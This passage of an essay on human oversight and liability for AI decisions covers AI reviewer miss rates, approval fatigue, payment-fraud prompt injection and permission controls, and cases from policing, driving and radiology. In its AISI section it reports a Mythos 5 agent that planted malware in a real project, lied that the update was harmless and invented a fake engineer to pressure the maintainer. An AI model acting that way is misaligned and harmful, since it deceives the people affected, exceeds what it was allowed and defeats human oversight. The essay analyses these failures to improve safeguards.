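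Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. Anthropic reports that, after it strengthened the reviewer, the new version caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version had missed, but let through about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. At 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer.

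### Controls that don't depend on the AI's judgement

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails and prepare payments. A fraudster sends an email with hidden text that gets the agent to redirect a £40,000 payment. The company can limit the damage even if the agent does what the fraudster wants.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the agent can draft payments but can't change bank details | The agent can't redirect the payment by itself | It can write a misleading request for an employee to approve |
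| Fixed limit: software caps total payments to a new account at £1,000 for two weeks | The fraudster can't take the other £39,000 during that time | The fraudster can take £1,000, or wait |
| Two-person approval: two employees must approve new bank details with their own logins | One deceived employee can't approve the change | Both may trust the agent's summary |

These are controlled systems, so they work even if the AI doesn't recognise the fraud. As in the earlier case file, one of the employees should also phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

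David C recommends a rule for setting permissions that he takes from an online discussion between two developers. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. A stranger can't change a supplier's bank details, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

### When software should act before a person

The best argument for letting an AI act alone in security is that attacks can move faster than people can respond. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). But the AI agents under test had begun acting outside their task three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block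 such actions as they happen.

As with overrides, how often the AI must be right depends on the size of the possible losses. If a wrong action causes a loss of *c* and a correct immediate action prevents a loss of *b*, software should act before a person does only if the chance that the AI is right is above *c*/(*c* + *b*). The figures below are made up.

| Action | Cost if the AI is wrong | Benefit of not waiting if it is right | How likely it must be to be right |
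|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | £200 | £20,000 | 1% |
| Wipe a server | £500,000 | £5,000 | 99% |
| Grant access to customer records | £200,000 | £50 | 99.98% |

Isolating a laptop cuts it off from the network but leaves its files intact, so the company can reconnect it later. Wiping a server may destroy data for good, and it adds little protection if the company has already isolated the server. A company can withdraw access it has granted, but nobody can retrieve the records a thief copied in the meantime.

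An AI's stated confidence isn't enough to meet the higher thresholds, because an attacker who can steer its answer may be able to raise its confidence too. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make the AI disconnect a whole office. The company should therefore set a fixed limit, such as 20 laptops an hour, on how many machines the AI can disconnect without a person's approval. It should also exclude from automatic disconnection any machines that people can't safely lose for an hour, such as those that run hospital equipment.

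### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every risky action creates another problem, *approval fatigue*, in which people receive so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In its first account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%.

Like a low override rate, these figures don't prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the testers received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it, whereas the AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic also published how often only one of the two blocked a command, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

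| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| AI reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the AI and the testers to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the AI alone. The testers would have added very little as a second check because they caught only about 5% of the commands that the AI missed. They also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

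Anthropic has an interest in these results because it wants customers to let its agents work for longer without interruption. The testers were working on a practice project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Nobody had designed the commands to deceive the AI reviewer, so it might do worse against a skilled attacker. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and most still approved an obviously dangerous command.

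People may review more carefully when they get fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those plans were probably rejected for their quality rather than their safety, but users were evidently reading them. If an analyst gets 200 requests a day and fixed rules can settle 190 of them, she can review the other ten in an hour, at six minutes each. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems.

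### The agent that pressed a software maintainer

The incident that AISI discovered in July 2026 shows what a person may face when the opponent is an AI agent. AISI had asked agents to break into a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

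In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. The agent wrongly inferred that it could reach its target by putting malware into myNetwork, a real program on the code-sharing site GitHub. It proposed an update containing the malware and waited for the maintainer to accept it.

NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the update was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly a German engineer, and used it to back up the first account and press the maintainer to accept the update. Demir began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according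 to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The test and Claude's evaluation both supported his first conclusion, and the maintainer rejected the update "for security reasons".

Demir succeeded because he could test the code. If he had only weighed the arguments, he would have been one person against two detailed replies, with no way to know that both came from the same agent. The maintainer had the authority to refuse the update, which could not take effect without approval, so delay was safe. A bank employee who has five minutes to answer an urgent payment request is in a much weaker position.

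The maintainer was also lucky, since nobody had asked Demir to look. AISI concluded that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. A project could rely less on luck if its software required two known maintainers to approve every newcomer's update after an isolated test. It should not leave the decision to an AI assistant. The agent had also posted hidden instructions on another of the developer's projects, aimed at their AI coding assistant. Demir used AI too, but for advice, and he could compare its answer with his own test results.

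The agent's own restraint would have been a poor safeguard. Anthropic later replayed the run many times without real internet access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In replays that began partway through the attack, Mythos 5 stopped on its own 2% of the time, or 5% when researchers edited the record to show that the developers were real. In replays that began early in the run, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, while newer Anthropic models did so 0% to 13% of the time. AISI cautions that the newer models more often stated that they were being tested, so they may not behave as well in real use.

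### The cancelled alert that still brought police

Nobody was trying to deceive the AI at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside after football practice with a bag of crisps. The school's gun-detection system, Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 cameras in the district, flagged the bag as a possible weapon. The Baltimore Banner published the school system's timeline:

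| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff reviewed the image and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrived, having received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, by his account to The Baltimore Banner. They found only the crisp bag.

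The reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes, but that didn't stop the police response. Omnilert had also sent the alert to school staff, and the principal didn't know that anyone had cancelled it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. She could therefore still involve the police, bypassing the review. Omnilert had flagged a possible weapon, but by the time the report reached the officers, it described a person with a weapon.

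A human reviewer needs control over every route by which the AI's output can take effect. In response, the school system planned to remind staff of the procedure in their annual training. That may help, but a frightened principal can forget a procedure she learned ten months ago. It would be safer for the software to send a cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and for the police dispatcher to ask whether a reviewer has confirmed the weapon.

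The school had good reason to alert the principal immediately, because a real gunman could hurt someone in two minutes. She could use that time to lock the doors, which is easy to undo. Sending armed officers to confront a teenager is much more dangerous, and here the review had finished 11 minutes before anyone contacted the officers.

### Face matches treated as proof

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns similar faces. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead to investigate. But the software has contributed to more than a dozen known wrongful arrests in the United States, including that of Robert Williams in Detroit, according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia. We can't calculate an error rate from that count without the number of searches, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to one police force.

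In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, and accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. A sheriff's office employee had put grainy surveillance photos through face-recognition software, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph from a line-up, and police used the match and the worker's identification to get an arrest warrant. This account comes from the ACLU of Florida, which represents Dillon in a lawsuit filed in June 2026.

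The line-up confirms the match less than it seems to, because the two pieces of evidence are closely related. Suppose one person in a million looks enough like the real suspect to fool a witness. A database of 10 million people would contain about ten such people, and the software is designed to find them. If the police put one in a line-up, the witness may well choose him. Her choice shows that he looks like the suspect, which the police already knew from the software.

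Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that, by accepted practice, police should never arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition match. That rule might not have protected Dillon, because the police could cite the line-up as a second ground. A better rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location records or a payment at the restaurant.

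According to the ACLU of Florida, the police had evidence of this kind, and it pointed away from Dillon. A search of licence-plate cameras had not found his car near the restaurant. The suspect was a "regular" there, while Dillon lived five hours away and had told police he had never been to the town. The lawsuit alleges that the police left these facts out of their warrant application. A judge can weigh only the evidence in the application, so police who rely on a face match should have to list the searches that failed to support it.

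## Who is held responsible when the reviewer only signed?

A judge signed the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest without knowing what the police had left out, according to Dillon's lawsuit. When someone signs a harmful decision without knowing much about the case, it helps to ask separately who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, who gets the blame, and who pays.

Different parties may cause a mistake, be best placed to prevent it, take the blame and bear the loss. Suppose an analyst approves forty of a fraud model's blocks in ten minutes, including one that wrongly stops a customer's £4,800 payment to a builder. The analyst and the model both contributed to the mistake, but her manager could most easily have prevented it by giving her fewer cases. The customer will probably blame the analyst, whose name is in the log. The bank will pay any compensation, because employers are generally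 liable for mistakes their employees make at work. If the bank pays nothing, the customer bears the loss.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually consider someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if that person caused or contributed to it and understood the situation well enough (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026, *Don't blame me*).

The analyst meets the first condition, because the block needed her approval. The second is harder to judge, because she didn't know about the builder, and ignorance is an excuse only if she couldn't reasonably have avoided it. If the bank had given her six minutes per case and she had spent them on her phone, she would be to blame for not knowing. But she had only 15 seconds per case, so most of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace, although she could still have told her manager that she was approving files without reading them.

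In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, where nobody is responsible for what the machine does. People are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, but a learning machine may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. The machine isn't a moral agent, so it can't be responsible either. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that an AI agent's independence can hide the human choices behind its actions.

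The argument's weak step is about prediction. A bank can't predict which honest payments its model will block, but a test can show that the model blocks about 5% of them. If the bank uses the model anyway, it has accepted those errors in advance. A responsibility gap is more plausible when an AI does something that testing gave no sign of, such as inventing a German engineer to put pressure on a software maintainer.

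In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever delegates work to an AI agent owes others an account of what it does, regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper calls this *strict moral answerability*. On this view, an organisation can be answerable even when no individual is. A bank, for example, would have to explain what limits it gave its agent and why it thought they were adequate, even if none of its employees had done anything wrong.

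*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the problem to assigning responsibility to any group. It warns against looking for a human scapegoat when nobody can trace a decision to a particular person. But it expects people to keep wanting an emotional resolution, which an organisation's explanation may not provide. For example, a grieving family may want a person to admit fault.

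### When reviewers stop feeling responsible

How much choice a reviewer has can affect whether she feels responsible. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI could grey out some that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from. They could also reject every action.

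The correct action was available in each of the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in every other group. They also felt they had less influence on the crash and knew less about the situation, which fits the two philosophical conditions. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. People with one action made the best decisions, but only because the AI had already chosen for them. Cutting the options from six to two didn't measurably improve accuracy.

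These participants felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. They rated the developer's responsibility about the same as the other groups did. The paper is inconsistent about the AI. Its abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

The participants were not experienced overseers, and no real drone could crash. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, so it doesn't show how responsible they actually were or whether a reviewer who feels more responsible catches more mistakes.

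Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer such choices instead of real ones. For example, a bank could give its analyst two buttons, "block" and "block and investigate". She might feel responsible for the result even though neither button releases the payment.

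### Two crashes and a chatbot

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also stopped sending a second employee on test drives and rarely checked recordings of its drivers' behavior. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor precautions against automation complacency among the contributing factors.

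Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber could also have prevented it and had more time to think about how.

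In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault for a fatal crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside, killing Benavides Leon and severely injuring Angulo.

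In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the losses at $129 million, so Tesla's 33% share of the compensation is $42.6 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

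The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

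The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues that a court shouldn't punish a manufacturer that met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver. McGee admitted speeding and looking down. But a manufacturer can expect some drivers to stop paying attention, since Bainbridge described in 1983 how badly people watch automated systems. Kroll and colleagues note that the car industry blamed crashes mainly on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* argued that responsibility was shared much more widely. McGee's recklessness and Tesla's failure to guard against it could both have contributed to the crash.

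After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

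| | Uber | *Benavides* | *Moffatt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have prevented the harm? | Vasquez and Uber | McGee and, on the jury's view, Tesla | Air Canada |
| Who got the legal blame? | Vasquez | McGee 67%, Tesla 33% | Air Canada |
| Who paid? | Uber, in a settlement | McGee, in a settlement, and Tesla if the verdict stands | Air Canada |

### From the road to the office

The Uber crash is closer to office review than *Benavides* is, because Vasquez was employed to watch a machine. McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, chose his own speed and reached for his phone. An analyst works at a pace her employer sets, so her share of the fault should usually be smaller than his.

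The analyst is also unlikely to be prosecuted for an honest mistake about a payment, though she could lose her job. McGee had to settle with the plaintiffs himself, but the analyst's employer would normally pay for her mistake. A court can therefore compensate the customer without deciding how much of the fault was hers.

Courts also generally compensate people more readily for injuries than for purely financial losses, unless a contract or a specific law protects the person who lost money. *Moffatt* is encouraging for customers because the tribunal held a company liable for a financial loss that its chatbot caused. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a reviewer who signed.

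*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that delegated a task to an AI agent (the agent's "principal") and the agent's reviewer. The book doesn't survey the case law, but none of the three cases contradicts the claim. The nearest example may be *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), in which an American judge fined a lawyer $3,000 for using cases invented by an AI tool, and two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the document without reading it. However, these fines were penalties for breaking a court rule, not shares of compensation, and the judge didn't fine the lawyers' firm.

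The claim is probably right, but it offers little guidance on how courts would divide the fault. Many disputes settle, and when an employer pays for its employee's mistake, nobody needs to work out each one's share.

The book argues that the organisation remains accountable. In its example, a lender's AI agent proposes freezing accounts, and a reviewer handles about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer approves unfair freezes, the book treats her approvals as evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly.

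### The radiologist's bind

Radiologists have reason to worry about disagreeing with an AI. In a *NEJM AI* study, 1,334 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had found the problem, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Lead author Michael Bernstein warned that missing something an AI had found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI. If the AI had also missed the problem, the radiologist gained little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure.

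Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which ten show a real problem. A radiologist correctly dismisses 88 of the 90 false flags and wrongly dismisses one of the ten true ones. That is excellent work, but a jury will hear only about the patient whose problem she missed. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. When an AI has flagged the scan, jurors also learn that the radiologist was alerted to the abnormality and dismissed it.

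She could protect herself by ordering further tests for all 100 patients, like the doctor who orders a needless thyroid biopsy. Treatment decisions may create the same pressure. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that jurors in American experiments are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

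Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong reduced the effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. 2 Minute Medicine reports that the researchers gave some participants two of the AI's error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of its flags that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of scans it clears that contain a problem. In the example above, the false discovery rate is 90%. A juror who knows this can see why a careful radiologist would dismiss most flags. A hospital that measures its AI's error rates can therefore protect its doctors as well as its patients.

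Whether a radiologist reads a scan alone before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors see her. In a follow-up study, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Some were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, and others that she had read it alone first and then again with the result. The jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once, AJMC (2026) reports.

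The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how she had worked. Hospitals therefore have a reason to have radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's answer, but they could end up adding a hurried first reading for the record. Everett's trial found no overall gain in accuracy when clinicians answered first, so reading each scan twice may protect the doctor more than the patient.

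Mock jurors don't sit through a trial, and their answers don't affect any real patient's compensation. According to AJMC (2026), the follow-up can't predict real outcomes, and nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem.

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable for an AI's harmful result. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

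### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to hold manufacturers liable. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and treats the software's developer as the manufacturer.

An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

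Under the directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person merely because someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective AI misses a tumour and a radiologist signs the report, the developer can still owe the patient full compensation. National law then determines whether the developer can recover some of the money from the hospital. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation.

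A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, but not every error meets that test. The eye-screening software described earlier missed about 13% of people with the disease in its trial, so one missed patient wouldn't show that it was defective.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. It would therefore not help most people wrongly refused a loan or accused of fraud by an AI. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

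### Who should pay?

One option is to make the deployer liable. Suppose a bank's analyst takes six minutes to review a block carefully, at a cost of £3. If one block in 20 is wrong, each wrong block costs a customer £200, and she catches 80% of the wrong ones, then a review saves customers an average of £8. A bank that compensated every wronged customer would pay for careful reviews, because each would cost £3 and save it £8, but a bank that compensated nobody would skip them.

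Most banks would be somewhere in between. If only 7% of wronged customers claimed, the rate at which people appealed Michigan's fraud findings, a review would save the bank 56p. In this example, careful reviews pay for themselves only if at least 37.5% of wronged customers receive compensation. Liability for deployers would therefore work much better if banks that discovered a mistake had to compensate the customer automatically.

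The deployer chooses the AI and hires the reviewers, but usually can't correct a fault in the model. Suppose 100 banks use a model that often blocks payments to builders, which costs each bank £10,000 a year in compensation. Fixing the fault would cost £500,000. No single bank would pay that much, but a developer liable for the full £1 million a year would.

Developers can try to pass responsibility to their users instead. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes how the terms for Cursor, an AI coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while one of Cursor's products can evaluate and approve code changes by itself. The user sets the criteria once, and the product records each result as an approval. Cursor requires human review only in some cases, such as when a security check finds a problem that needs it.

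*Acting with AI* (2026) would divide fault according to what each party did. In one of its examples, an AI agent responds to criticism by publishing a personal attack on the critic. The operator's share of the fault depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer may be mainly liable if the system let the agent publish such attacks without specific permission or review.

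Heavy liability could also make developers withdraw useful products. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the award against Tesla would discourage companies from developing safety technology. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, replies that punitive damages finally make Tesla pay for overselling Autopilot. The foundation's worry is more reasonable for punitive damages than for compensation, which only makes a company pay for the harm it caused.

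A third option is to hold whoever set the reviewer's workload liable. This is often a manager at the deployer, but it can be an outside firm. Suppose a bank pays a contractor 50p per case to review cases. An analyst who spends 15 seconds on each earns the contractor £120 an hour, while one who spends six minutes earns it £5. If the contractor had to pay for the mistakes that hurried analysts missed, it would demand a higher fee or refuse the work.

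A bank manager could become the new scapegoat if the directors gave her too little money to hire enough analysts. She might also give each analyst more time without checking whether the extra time helped. The bank should therefore record who set each quota, how many minutes it allowed per case, and what budget that person had. If an analyst then approved a harmful block after 15 seconds, the log would include both her name and the name of whoever allowed her only 15 seconds.
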